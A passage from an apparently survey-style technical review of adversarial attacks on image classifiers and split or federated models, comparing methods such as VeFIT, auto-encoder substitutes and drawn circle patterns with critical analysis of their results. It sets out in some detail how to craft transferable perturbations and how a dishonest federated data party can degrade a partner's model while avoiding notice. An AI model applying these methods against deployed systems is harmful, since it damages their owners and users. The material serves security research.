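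SLADV at λ = 1 is not a no-box attack under any of the definitions given earlier, because the attacker helps to train the victim and adjusts it to suit the attack. Fan and colleagues argue that clients can't notice the change by looking at the gradients they receive. Clients do see the resulting accuracy, which is two to three points lower, but they have no honest training run to compare it with.

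### Changing the features on the way

A party to a split model can also alter the features it sends instead of the image. Shabbir and colleagues define adversarial attacks on split learning this way. In their untargeted formula, the attacker adds a change ξ, with no entry larger than ε, to the features z and chooses ξ to maximise the difference between z and z + ξ.

If the difference is ordinary distance, this formula doesn't give the attacker any direction. The distance is the length of ξ, which is largest when every entry is +ε or −ε, so choosing the signs at random is as good a solution as any other. In a feature attack on pixels, the encoder at least determines which features can move furthest within the budget. Here the attacker changes the features directly, so the attack loses the unequal sensitivities that can make a poor surrogate head useful.

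Changing features gives the attacker more freedom than changing pixels. Pixel budgets exist because people might notice a changed picture, but few people look at features. A compromised camera could send the features of a different image, and the victim model would return the output for that image. This attack needs a suitable recording, but no gradients, surrogate or knowledge of the head. A check at the receiving end that limits how far the features may move would prevent it.

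The two attacks that Shabbir and colleagues cite for this category, SLADV and AdvUSL, both change the input image. AdvUSL, which He, Hu and colleagues presented in 2024, is a targeted attack on U-shaped split learning with several clients. It repeatedly adjusts an image within a pixel budget so that its features approach those of the attacker's chosen class. Shabbir and colleagues place it among the attacks that benefit from knowing the architecture of the client's layers and having data similar to the client's. They give no success rates, so AdvUSL can't be compared with SLADV. AdvUSL uses the same principle as the guide image, but the attacker must also imitate the first layers.

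### A surrogate for the other party's head

In vertical federated learning, the data party chooses what to send each time, and the task party pays for each answer. Huang and colleagues studied a data party that behaves honestly during training but cheats after the model is deployed. They present their attack, VeFIT, in a paper that mainly proposes a way to audit such a party.

The attacker first needs labels. Earlier work had shown that a data party can infer some labels from the gradients it receives. Huang and colleagues do not run this inference, but assume that it has succeeded for 10% of the training set. The attacker uses these labels to train a two-layer surrogate head on the data party's features alone. It then jointly optimises a fixed noise pattern added to all of its data and a change to the weights of its own encoder. The loss rewards wrong answers from the surrogate head and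 penalises features that move far from their honest values, so that the task party will not notice. The attacker needs no feedback from the working system, whereas another attack, VTarbel, uses the victim's predicted labels.

The surrogate has a blind spot that doesn't occur with a single encoder. If the true head is linear, the score of class c is

z_c = w_c·h_d + v_c·h_t + b_c,

where h_d and h_t are the features of the data party and the task party. The attacker can change only the first term. When h_d and h_t are correlated, a surrogate that sees only h_d will credit it with influence that really belongs to h_t. Suppose each party has a single feature with variance 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the true score is simply h_t. The best linear surrogate predicts the score as 0.8·h_d. The attacker expects to raise the score by 0.8 for every unit added to h_d, but the true score doesn't move.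 The training gradients would have revealed this, since the data party's share of them would be zero. Labels alone can't.

Huang and colleagues found the surrogate good enough on all four datasets they tried. They split each dataset's features between the two parties and had the data party cheat on every sample. The last column is based on the assumption that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

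| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, 2 classes | 74.97% | 54.22% | 28% |
| Credit card fraud, 2 classes | 97.97% | 48.64% | 50% |
| Medical-MNIST, medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 66.99% | 34.67% | 48% |

Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy on the two-class tasks falls close to random guessing. An attack that reversed every answer would leave accuracy near zero, but a fixed change to the features can't easily do that. With a linear head, such a change favors the same class for every customer, so customers in that class are still classified correctly. If the fraud data had equal numbers of both classes, a change that sent every sample to one class would leave an accuracy of 50%, close to the measured 48.64%. This is a large loss of accuracy for a bank, but shifting every sample's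 features in the same direction could explain it, without any detailed knowledge of the head.

The attack worked best when the surrogate head had the same depth as the real one, though other depths also worked. Accuracy fell gradually as the data party cheated on a larger share of samples, so an attacker can lower the risk of discovery by cheating on fewer samples, but does less damage.

These results are hard to compare with those of attacks that have a pixel budget, because VeFIT limits how far the features move with a penalty instead of a fixed ε, and it changes the attacker's encoder as well as the data. The main results do not separate the effect of changing the encoder from that of changing the data. They also do not show how accurate the task party would be if the data party sent meaningless features of the same size. Such features would already cause many errors where the task party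 depends heavily on its partner, as it presumably does when each holds part of the same picture. Only the damage beyond that would be due to the surrogate head.

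## Experiments with collected images and no part of the victim

The attackers in the previous experiments had part of the victim model, even if only its first few layers. An attacker with no part of it has to train a substitute model on whatever images they can collect.

An ordinary deep classifier trained on only a few dozen images memorises them, which limits its use as a substitute for the victim. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 images to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The networks soon fitted those images, but on new images of the same two classes VGG averaged 68.49% accuracy and ResNet 63.65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Standard remedies such as dropout and adding randomly altered copies of the images helped only a little.

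Such a classifier gives an attacker poor gradients. It may separate the classes by any detail that differs among 20 pictures, such as a patch of sky, and a victim trained on over a million images is unlikely to rely on that detail. With a budget of 25.5/255, perturbations made on these classifiers lowered the average accuracy of eight ImageNet victims only from 87.55% to 81.29%.

### Redrawing pictures instead of naming them

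Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, in which an encoder E extracts features from an image and a decoder D turns them back into an image. One advantage is that each training example provides more information. Twenty binary labels contain 20 bits in total, while an image that the network must reproduce specifies a value for every pixel.

Plain copying is too easy, however, because a network can pass the pixels through without learning what distinguishes one object from another. Two of the training tasks therefore damage the image first. In the rotation task, the network receives an image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and must output it upright. In the jigsaw task, it receives four shuffled tiles and must put them in order. If T is the rotation or the shuffle, both tasks minimise the average of

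|D(E(T(x))) − x|²,

which requires no labels.

Prototypical reconstruction requires class labels, because the network must turn every image of a class into that class's prototype, a picture the attacker picks at random. The strongest version attaches 20 decoders to one encoder, and each decoder has its own pair of prototypes.

An auto-encoder has no class scores, so the attack needs a different loss. Let r be the decoder's output for the perturbed image, r₊ a picture the output should resemble and r₋ a picture from the other class. With one such r₋, the loss is

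L = ln(1 + exp(λ(|r − r₊|² − |r − r₋|²))),

where λ is a scaling constant. For the prototypical model, r₊ is the prototype of the image's own class. For the rotation and jigsaw models, it is the clean image itself. Raising L moves the output away from r₊ and towards r₋.

Comparing distances amounts to using a linear surrogate head, as in the centroid attack. Here the head acts on the decoder's output, and its weights are proportional to r₋ − r₊, the difference between two images.

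After 200 small gradient steps on L, the attack runs a second stage of 100 steps. This stage takes the change Δ₀ that the first perturbation causes in the encoder's features and looks for a new perturbation whose feature change Δ maximizes Δ·Δ₀. The first stage matters little. When Li and colleagues skipped it and took the direction from an image of the other class, the victims' average accuracy was 32.47%, compared with 31.26% for the full attack. Most of the attack's strength evidently comes from the encoder and from having an image of another class.

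### What labels added in 2020

The test used 5,000 ImageNet images, ten from each of 500 classes. Each auto-encoder trained on 20 images from two classes, including the images to be attacked, so the attack needed 250 auto-encoders. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight victims, which was 87.55% on clean images.

| Substitute | Labels in training | ε = 25.5/255 | ε = 20.4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
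| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | Yes | 81.29% | 81.64% |
| Plain auto-encoder, 20 images | No | 57.78% | 65.13% |
| Jigsaw, 20 images | No | 46.04% | 54.41% |
| Rotation, 20 images | No | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototypical, one decoder, 20 images | Yes | 33.94% | 45.73% |
| Prototypical, 20 decoders, 20 images | Yes | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | Yes | 36.26% | 39.24% |

At the larger budget, the best attack with labels left the victims 14 points less accurate than the best attack without labels. Assuming neither attack corrected any wrong answers, the one with labels changed 64% of the victims' correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 48% for the one without. Some of the gap comes from the extra decoders, since it shrinks to 11 points with one decoder, as in the rotation model.

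The gap measures only the value of labels in training. When Li and colleagues attack the rotation and jigsaw models, they still take r₋ from the other class, so the attacker has to know which images are in the same class. An attacker with no labels at all might do worse than 45.35%.

The auto-encoders trained on 20 images outperformed the ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million only at the larger budget, and the two attacks weren't equally elaborate. Li and colleagues used their second stage on the auto-encoders but describe only the basic iterative attack for the ResNet-50. The evidence that the small classifier fails is stronger. With another method designed to improve transfer, the victims' accuracy was 77.39% under attacks from the small classifier and 28.82% under attacks from the prototypical model.

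The comparison includes no random-noise control. Perturbations from the small classifier caused little damage, which suggests that random noise would not do much either. But they caused almost the same damage at both budgets, so they may not have used the full budget, whereas the random-noise control would. The auto-encoders' perturbations sometimes left visible moiré-like patterns at the larger budget.

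Li and colleagues also attacked face verification, in which a model compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. They trained each substitute on ten photographs of two people and used a budget of 25.5/255 against two victims, FaceNet and CosFace. They report the results as curves of correct against false acceptances rather than as a single accuracy. Prototypical models with five decoders were the most effective substitutes against FaceNet, ahead of even one pretrained on a large collection of faces. Among the label-free tasks, rotation worked best. The jigsaw models failed to learn, partly because shuffling the tiles breaks up the structure of a face. The attack also worked on a commercial celebrity recogniser.

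### Training the substitute against perturbations

Rotation and jigsaw make memorising harder, but a network with millions of weights can still store 20 pictures and learn to retrieve each one from a few telltale pixels. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2022) makes those pixels unreliable by training an auto-encoder F in two alternating steps.

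1. Starting from a clean image x, take one gradient step of size 2/255 that raises |F(T(x′)) − x|². This gives a perturbed image x′ that the network restores badly.
2. Update the network's weights to lower

|F(T(x′)) − x|² + |F(T(x)) − x|² + |E(T(x′)) − E(T(x))|².

The first two terms train the network to restore the perturbed and the clean image, and the third trains the encoder to produce similar features for both. Because the perturbation changes as the network changes, a shortcut that depends on exact pixel values stops working, and the network has to use patterns that remain after small changes to the image.

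Malik and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss of their networks changes more gradually around the trained weights than that of the 2020 auto-encoders. Longer training strengthened their attack but not the older one. Both results fit the explanation that their method reduces memorising, although neither measures it directly.

They used the same images and budget as Li and colleagues and seven of the same eight victims. Those seven averaged 87.14% clean accuracy in the 2020 tests. All other figures are accuracy under attack at 25.5/255.

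| Training task | Labels | 2020 method | With training against perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | No | 43.71% | 24.81% |
| Rotation | No | 43.27% | 26.87% |
| Prototypical, several decoders | Yes | 29.29% | 22.84% |

The gap between the best attack with labels and the best attack without them shrinks from 14 points to 2, and the new attack without labels is stronger than the old one with labels. At a budget of 20.4/255, the gap shrinks from about 10 points to 3. Against four vision transformers, at the larger budget, it shrinks from 10 points to 4.

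The fall from 43.71% to 24.81% can't all be attributed to the new training, because Malik and colleagues also changed the attack on the label-free models. They dropped the picture from the other class and only maximised the restoration error |F(T(x′)) − x|², so the attack needs no labels at any stage. For the prototypical models, they kept the 2020 attack and changed only the training, and the victims' accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

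This training works best with small perturbations. When the training perturbation grew from 2/255 to 8/255, the jigsaw attack weakened and the victims' accuracy rose from 24.81% to 35.94%. A very robust auto-encoder can restore almost any perturbed image, so an attacker has trouble finding a perturbation that disrupts it. The prototypical models were less sensitive to the size of the training perturbation, and their attack was strongest at 4/255, where the victims' accuracy was 22.30%.

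### Unlabeled images from another domain

An attacker without photographs of the victim's subject may still have many other pictures. Malik and colleagues trained one auto-encoder on each of three large unlabeled collections and used each one to attack the ImageNet images. The next table gives the results at the smaller budget of 20.4/255, averaged over the same seven victims.

| Training images | Number | Rotation | Jigsaw |
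|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, including the attacked images | 20 per auto-encoder | 40.37% | 39.14% |
| COCO, everyday photographs | 40,000 | 35.72% | 43.60% |
| Paintings | 79,000 | 30.48% | 44.42% |
| Comics | 50,000 | 39.16% | 52.65% |

With the rotation task, all three collections from other domains did at least as well as 20 images from the right domain, and paintings did ten points better, but all three did worse with the jigsaw task. The collections differ in size as well as domain, so the table can't isolate the effect of domain. A test with 20 paintings, or with 79,000 ImageNet photographs, would help separate the two effects.

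Comics were the worst source for both tasks, even though there were more of them than COCO photographs. They also benefited most from training against perturbations. With the 2020 training, an auto-encoder that had learned to turn comics upright left the victims with 62.46% accuracy, 23 points higher than with training against perturbations. Perhaps the flat colours and heavy outlines of comics give a network easy cues that photographs lack, and the perturbations force it to learn others.

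An attack that only disturbs restoration can also work on tasks other than classification. Perturbations from the auto-encoder for upright paintings lowered the average precision of DETR, a model that finds and names objects, from 39.7 to 11.9. They also lowered the overlap score of DINO, which Malik and colleagues used to outline objects in video, from 61.8 to 46.9. The drop was much smaller for segmentation, and the paper does not explain why.

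### Using only the first layers

Sun and colleagues went back to the ordinary classifier and examined which part of it fails. Their surrogate was a reduced ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 ImageNet images, an average of one per class. It correctly classified 96.38% of its training images but only 2.36% of test images, so by the reasoning of 2020 its gradients should be useless.

A few images are enough to train the early layers if the training alters the images heavily at random. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the guide-image attack on only those layers, matching the attacked image's features to those of an image from another class.

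The victims in the table are seven ImageNet classifiers with an average clean accuracy of 66.99%. All rows use PGD, and the surrogate in the last row is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's full training set.

| Part of the surrogate under attack | Training images | ε = 25.5/255 | ε = 12.75/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 1,000 | 50.31% | 58.80% |
| First layers | 1,000 | 26.69% | 47.58% |
| First layers, with Error TransFormer | 1,000 | 17.37% | 42.61% |
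| Final output | 1.2 million | 14.25% | 23.69% |

A substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is for an attack. At the larger budget, moving the attack from the output to the first layers of the same badly trained network lowered the victims' accuracy by another 24 points, so its early layers were evidently usable despite the poor training. In the 2020 results, the prototypical auto-encoders, used as classifiers, reached 73.12% accuracy on new images, only about five points more than the small VGG classifier, but their perturbations transferred far better.

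### Weight errors as input errors

The surrogate's first layers still differ from the victim's. The Error TransFormer is a way to prepare for that difference without knowing it. Let w be the surrogate's first-layer weights, and suppose that the victim's are w + wA for some unknown matrix A. Then

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax).

The victim's layer gives the same output for the image x as the surrogate's layer gives for x + Ax. For example, if a surrogate weight is 2 and the victim's is 2.2, A is 0.1. The victim's output for a pixel value of 100 is 220, which is also the surrogate's output for 110. The attacker can therefore treat an error in the weights as a change in the input.

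This helps because nobody can say which change in the weights would bring the surrogate closer to the victim, but an attacker can recognise a bad change in the input. It is one that pulls the features of the attacked image and the guide image apart again. The attack searches for the worst such changes and for an image that withstands them:

min over x′, max over Δ_s and Δ_g, of d(φ(x′ + Δ_s), φ(x_g + Δ_g)).

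Here φ stands for the first layers, x_g is the guide image, and d measures the difference between two sets of features. The perturbed image x′ must stay within ε of the original, and the simulated errors Δ_s and Δ_g must stay within a separate limit τ.

The simulation is only approximate. The true errors would be Ax′ and Ax_g, with the same A in both, but the attack lets them vary independently and so guards against combinations that can't occur. Convolutional layers are also hard to simulate exactly because they apply the same weights to overlapping patches. The corrections for two neighbouring patches may require different changes to the pixels they share, in which case no single change to the image reproduces the error exactly.

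Judging by the table, the Error TransFormer lowers the victims' accuracy by about nine points, from 26.69% to 17.37%. But Sun and colleagues also replaced plain distance with a contrastive loss in these runs, so part of the drop may come from the loss. When they simulated errors by changing the weights instead of the input, the victims' accuracy was 29.81%, which is more direct support for working on the input.

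### How close the attack comes to full training data

According to the paper's abstract, the attack's success rate is only about 3% lower than that of an attack with complete training data. This is the difference between 17.37% and 14.25% in the table, and it depends on several choices.

It applies to PGD at a budget of 25.5/255. At half that budget, the difference is 19 points, and the lightweight attack breaks 36% of the victims' correct answers while the full-data attack breaks 65%. The full-data attack also works better with input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step, than with PGD. It then lowered the victims' accuracy to 9.74% at the larger budget, eight points below the lightweight attack's best result.

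On CIFAR-10, the lightweight and full-data attacks differed greatly even at a budget of 25.5/255. With PGD, the lightweight attack reduced the victims' accuracy from 93.74% on clean images to 22.38%, and the full-data attack reduced it to 3.11%. On ImageNet, the budget is probably so large that many methods bring accuracy close to the same minimum. As in the 2020 paper, the comparisons lack a random-noise control.

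The number of images mattered. With 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, the lightweight attack matched the full-data attack at the larger budget. It still had some effect with ten images or even two.

Sun and colleagues found that the attack worked nearly as well when they trained the surrogate without labels. In one test they used contrastive learning, which rewards a network for giving similar features to two altered versions of one image and different features to different images. The victims' accuracy under attack was 18.08%, compared with 17.37% when the surrogate was trained with labels. It was 20.16% when the surrogate was trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. Leaving out the random alterations of the training images weakened the attack far more, raising the victims' accuracy to 35.50%.

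In principle, the guide image must come from a different class than the attacked image, and ensuring this would require labels. With 1,000 classes, however, a random guide image has the same class as the attacked image only about once in a thousand draws. Against a victim with two equally common classes, a random guide image would be useless half the time, so labels would probably matter more.

A surrogate trained on STL-10 did slightly better than any of these, with 15.96%. But that surrogate was a larger network (a ResNet-50), and STL-10 has more than 1,000 images, so the result doesn't mean that images from elsewhere are better. It is consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding that an attacker can make up for the wrong kind of images with more of them.

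### A game between a generator and a classifier

An attacker with thousands of labeled images can train a good classifier, but the victim may not share its weaknesses. Bose and colleagues address this with a game. A generator g receives an image x, its true label y and some random numbers z, and outputs a perturbed image within the budget. A classifier f from the victim's family learns to classify these images correctly. The game is

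max over g, min over f, of E[loss(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ · E_ref[loss(f(x), y)].

The first term is the classifier's average loss on the perturbed images. The second, weighted by λ, is its loss on clean images that resemble the victim's training data. As the classifier learns to resist the current perturbations, the generator has to find others that still work. Malik and colleagues also benefited from training a substitute against perturbations, but they made theirs with a single gradient step and used them only to train the network.

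Let V be the value of the game for the best possible generator. By definition, the loss on perturbed images plus λ times the clean loss is at least V for every classifier in the family. A victim in the family with clean loss c therefore has a loss of at least V − λc on the perturbed images. The clean term makes this bound more useful because the generator no longer has to be optimized against classifiers that resist every perturbation but classify clean images badly.

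Bose and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the family also contains a classifier whose loss no generator can raise above V, so no generator can guarantee a higher loss against every classifier in the family. The loss must be convex, the generator must be allowed to be any function that respects the budget, and the family of classifiers must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member.

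Linear heads on a fixed encoder meet the last condition, so the theorem covers the hidden-head attacker. Neural networks of a fixed architecture don't meet it, because the average of two networks is usually not a network of the same size. Bose and colleagues say they don't prove the result for neural networks, and they also don't prove that training reaches the best generator.

The guarantee also concerns average loss rather than errors. A two-class model that always gives the correct answer 55% confidence makes no errors, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.60, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both answers 50%. And V may be small if one classifier in the family resists perturbations well, even if the victim doesn't.

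For a linear two-class model, the best generator has a simple form. With labels y = ±1, it outputs

x − y·ε·sign(w*),

where w* is the weight vector of the classifier that best resists such changes. Every image of one class receives the same perturbation, and every image of the other class receives its opposite. The attack thus moves the averages of the two classes towards each other, and it needs the true label of every image to know which way to move it.

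### The game's results

In the experiment closest to this section's setting, Bose and colleagues split each dataset into separate sets of 10,000 images and trained the attacker on one set and the victims on others. The attacker knew the victims' architecture, which was LeNet for the handwritten digits of MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The paper reports success rates but gives neither their denominator nor the victims' clean accuracy.

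| Attack | MNIST, ε = 76.5/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack with momentum | 87.5% | 56.8% |
| Iterative attack with input diversity | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial Example Games | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The game outperforms the momentum attack by a large margin on CIFAR-10, but input diversity achieves most of that gain without a generator. On MNIST, the two are tied. Varying the image slightly at each step seems to keep an attack from overfitting to one classifier almost as well as training against a changing classifier does.

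In a further test, the attacker had the victims' own training data. Both iterative attacks then raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 99.9%, and the game raised it to 98.5%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because the architecture may differ. Still, they suggest that for an attacker who knows the architecture, having a different sample of images is a real obstacle to a simple attack and a smaller one to the game.

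When the attacker had the training data but not the architecture, the game did better than the iterative attacks in most cases. With a VGG-16 as the attacker's classifier, it raised the error of ResNet-18 victims from 13.1% to 96.1%, while input diversity raised it to 64.5%. With a Wide ResNet, the first version of the game did worse than input diversity against several victims, but a revised version did better against most of them. Bose and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet and call larger datasets a major challenge.

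### Labeled and unlabeled collections compared

The next table compares the best result with labels to the best result without labels for the ImageNet attacks at 25.5/255. The first two rows use the same victims and images, so they can be compared directly. The third row uses different images and less accurate victims, so only the gap within that row is informative.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | With labels | Without labels | Gap |
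|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 images per model | 87.14% | 29.29% | 43.27% | 14.0 points |
| Malik and colleagues, 20 images per model | 87.14% | 22.84% | 24.81% | 2.0 points |
| Sun and colleagues, 1,000 images | 66.99% | 17.37% | 18.08% | 0.7 points |

The large gap in 2020 therefore came mostly from how the attackers used their unlabeled images rather than from a lack of information in them. Keeping labels secret gives an owner little protection against this kind of attack, at least when the victim has many classes and the budget is large. None of these experiments tests a victim with two classes.

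Sun and colleagues report that their lightweight attack clearly beats the 2020 attack, reducing the victims' accuracy to 17.37%, compared with 29.29%. But their figures for the older attack match those in the original paper, where the victims were much more accurate on clean images. SENet's clean accuracy, for example, was 90.14% in the 2020 tests and 51.28% in theirs. As a share of the victims' correct answers, the lightweight attack breaks 74% and the 2020 attack 66%. Malik and colleagues' attacks break 74% with labels and 72% without, so these results don't show that the lightweight attack is stronger than theirs. It needs less computation, because it uses one surrogate in place of 250 auto-encoders.

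The game should be compared separately. It reached an 87.0% success rate on CIFAR-10 with less than a third of the ImageNet budget, but it used 10,000 labeled images and knowledge of the architecture.

The number of classes in the labels may also matter. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) trained perturbation generators against substitutes with 2, 14 and 25 classes and found that more classes generally gave better transfer, even when the victim had many more classes and the two sets of labels only partly overlapped. Collections with more classes usually also have more images and more variety, either of which could help alone. Still, the result suggests that the two-class collections of 2020 were a handicap.

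### Pretrained substitutes and other kinds of data

Attackers can make up for a shortage of images by using a large public model. *MF-CLIP* (2023) uses the pretrained CLIP model as its substitute and trains a generator to raise CLIP's loss on collected images, which must not come from the victim's training set. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture or the distribution of its data. This would not be a no-box attack by Li and colleagues' definition, but a real attacker has no reason to avoid a model that anyone can download.

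*Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition with Skeleton-Motion-Informed Gradient* (2023) applies learning without labels to data other than photographs. It attacks models that recognise actions from the movement of a person's joints. The attacker has recordings but no labels, and uses contrastive learning to train an encoder that groups similar movements together. These groups stand in for the unknown classes, and the attack uses recordings with dissimilar features to guide how it changes a movement.

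*NoPain* (2025) uses no surrogate classifier to attack models that recognise objects from point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. It turns the point clouds into features and computes an optimal transport map, which rearranges random noise into the distribution of those features with the least total movement. This map can jump abruptly from one group of features to another. The attack shifts an object's features towards these jumps, where the groups mix, on the assumption that such objects will be hard for different victims to classify. Because the jumps depend on the data and not on any classifier, the attack cannot overfit to a surrogate, and it needs no repeated gradient steps.

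## Experiments without images from the victim's task

An attacker who has no images from the victim's task can draw a pattern, as Zhang and colleagues do with Hybrid Image Transformation, or train on other tasks, as Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) do in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*. The attacker can also start from a public model. *MF-CLIP* uses CLIP, and so does UnivIntruder, the attack that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) present in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*.

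These attacks differ a great deal in what they need to know, and MF-CLIP does use images from the victim's task in its experiments.

| Attack | Models used | Images used to prepare the attack | Knowledge of the victim's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Image Transformation | None | None | None |
| Universal surrogate (Qin and colleagues) | Classifiers for other tasks | Labeled images from other tasks | None |
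| MF-CLIP | CLIP | Labeled images from the test set of the victim's own dataset | Complete |
| UnivIntruder (Xu and colleagues) | CLIP | Labeled images from a public dataset | Class names |

### A drawn pattern

The low frequencies of a photograph are its gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. The high frequencies are abrupt changes, such as edges, fur or the weave of cloth. Blurring a photograph keeps the low frequencies, and subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the high ones.

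Zhang and colleagues argue that classifiers depend heavily on the high frequencies in an image. In an early layer of the classifier Inception-v3, about three quarters of the feature maps responded more strongly to edges and texture than to plain areas. Zhang's group also used a blur to split images into a blurred part and a high-frequency part. When the blur was wide enough, ten ImageNet classifiers recognised the high-frequency part more often than the blurred part, even though the high-frequency part looks mostly black to a person.

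Their attack therefore weakens an image's own fine detail and adds other fine detail:

x′ = clip(x∗G + λ · (p − p∗G)).

Here p is a drawn pattern, ∗G means blurring with a 17 × 17 filter, and λ is 1. Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With ε = 16/255, a pixel of 100 in an even grey area stays at 100 after blurring. If the pattern adds 60, clipping limits the result to 116. At a sharp edge, blurring might lower a pixel from 200 to 150. The clipped result is then 184 whether the pattern adds 30 or subtracts 30. The edge becomes weaker, and the pattern has no effect there.

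The best pattern was a set of 12 concentric circles, repeated in a six-by-six grid. It succeeded on 98.13% of images at a budget of 25.5/255 and on 88.67% at 16/255, averaged over ten ImageNet victims that classified every clean image correctly.

They report 68.74% for the best auto-encoder attack of 2020, but that is an error rate, which includes images that the victims already misclassified. The older attack caused the victims to misclassify about 64% of the images they had initially classified correctly. On the eight architectures that both papers attacked, the drawn circles raised this to 97.8%. The papers used different images, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

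Most of the effect comes from adding the pattern. Without first blurring the image, the circles still succeeded on 84.72% of images at 16/255, four points less than with blurring. Repetition mattered more than blurring, since a single large set of circles reached only 64.76%. An attacker can copy the finished pattern without using any model, but Zhang and colleagues chose its shape, repetition and density by measuring success on the same ten victim models.

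### Small change or strong corruption

With a budget of 25.5/255, neighbouring pixels that were equal can end up 51 levels apart, a fifth of the full brightness range. In a plain area such as a wall or sky, regular circles of that strength should be easy to see. Zhang and colleagues compare examples at 16/255 and judge theirs less noticeable than those of three other attacks, but they did not ask viewers. Xu and colleagues tested their own perturbations on ten volunteers. At 16/255, the volunteers rated nearly all images as normal and found no visible perturbation in 64.5% of them. At 32/255, most perturbations were perceptible. Their pattern was different, so these results are only a rough guide to how visible the circles are.

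Zhang and colleagues included random-noise controls. In one, they moved randomly chosen pixel values up or down by exactly ε, which is the fair way to run this control. In another, they moved all pixels in a row together. The row noise fooled the victims more often at every strength, which led the researchers to try regular shapes. They plot these results and the effect of blurring alone but give no numbers, so it is hard to tell exactly how much more often the circles fool the victims than noise does.

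In another test, which serves as a control, they replaced the circles with the fine detail of an ordinary photograph and left the rest of the method unchanged, including the blur and the budget of 16/255. Four photographs gave average success rates of 25.66% to 39.01%. Blurring and adding irrelevant detail therefore cause a fair number of errors, but less than half as many as the circles.

The altered images also keep enough information for a classifier to recognise them. Three victims hardened by adversarial training and a feature-denoising design misclassified 8.72% to 14.52% of the clean images and 13.64% to 20.68% of the attacked ones at 16/255, although Zhang and colleagues had enlarged the pattern to suit these victims. If the attack had destroyed the content of the images, these models should have failed as well. The ordinary victims seem specifically vulnerable to regular texture.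 ResNet-152 put 75.75% of the images it got wrong into one class, "shower curtain", and the researchers note that shower curtains often have similar repeating circles.

The changes are large, but their shape matters as much as their size. The attack is weaker at smaller budgets. At 10/255, it made classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft misclassify 38.85% of images on average. The paper doesn't give these classifiers' accuracy on clean images, but one rival attack caused errors on only 5.64%, so errors on clean images can't explain much of the result. The drawn circles worked about as well against these classifiers as Beyond ImageNet Attack, which trains a generator on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and reached 35.50% or 48.05%, depending on its substitute model.

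### A surrogate trained on other tasks

Qin and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts an image without knowing which dataset it comes from, what the victim's classes are or what image size the victim uses. The attacker has access to labeled datasets for other tasks and a trained classifier for each. Qin and colleagues call these classifiers the source models. They use the datasets and source models to train a network U, the universal surrogate, which has 1,000 outputs that don't correspond to any classes.

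U's only purpose is to supply gradients for an attack. The attacker doesn't know the correct label, so the attack raises the entropy of U's output,

H(d) = −Σ d_i · ln d_i,

where d_i is the probability U gives to output i. Entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely, so raising it makes U as uncertain as possible. Training has an inner and an outer level:

1. Take images from every source dataset and change each with one gradient step that raises the entropy of U's output.
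2. Give the changed images to the source models and compute their cross-entropy loss on the true labels.
3. Update the weights of U to raise that loss, and repeat.

The inner level treats the source images as if they were unknown. The outer level changes U so that attacks computed on it work better against real classifiers. This trains U directly to produce gradients that transfer, whereas ordinary substitutes learn to classify images, with no guarantee that their gradients will transfer.

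Qin and colleagues attack a new image by taking ten steps that raise U's entropy, then moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction those steps moved it. The table gives success rates at ε = 15/255 on images the victims classified correctly, averaged over three or four victims. Training U used none of the victims' label sets. The FGSM column gives the rates for a one-step attack on the source models themselves, with the same final move.

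| Victims' task | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Universal surrogate | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 32.6% | 52.1% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 56.2% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet, 351 categories, 84 × 84 pixels | 43.5% | 72.7% | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet, 257 other categories, 56 × 56 pixels | 42.6% | 75.1% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| CUB, bird species | 50.8% | 23.2% | 67.3% | 79.3% |
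| Public ImageNet classifiers, 392 further categories | Not given | 7.7% | 33.7% | 35.1% |

For the bird species, the only source was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The other rows use three source datasets.

The highest rates come from victims that were already poor classifiers. Qin and colleagues trained the victims in the first four rows themselves, without the random alterations of images that usually improve accuracy. On the two small-image ImageNet tasks, even FGSM on unrelated source models turned about three quarters of the correct answers into wrong ones. The last row is more informative, because FGSM had almost no effect on the public ImageNet classifiers, while the surrogate still made a third of their correct answers wrong. However, two of the surrogate's three source datasets also came from ImageNet, so they differed from the victim's task in their categories but not in their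 style of photograph.

Success also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the only source, success fell from 71.5% to 23.3% when Qin and colleagues left out the final move to the full ε. The published comparisons don't include a random-noise control at the same full strength, which would show how much of the 71.5% depends on U. The FGSM results are a partial substitute. When the researchers lowered the budget to 8/255, the surrogate's average success on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.5% to 52.9% and FGSM's fell from 56.2% to 27.6%, so the surrogate's relative advantage grew.

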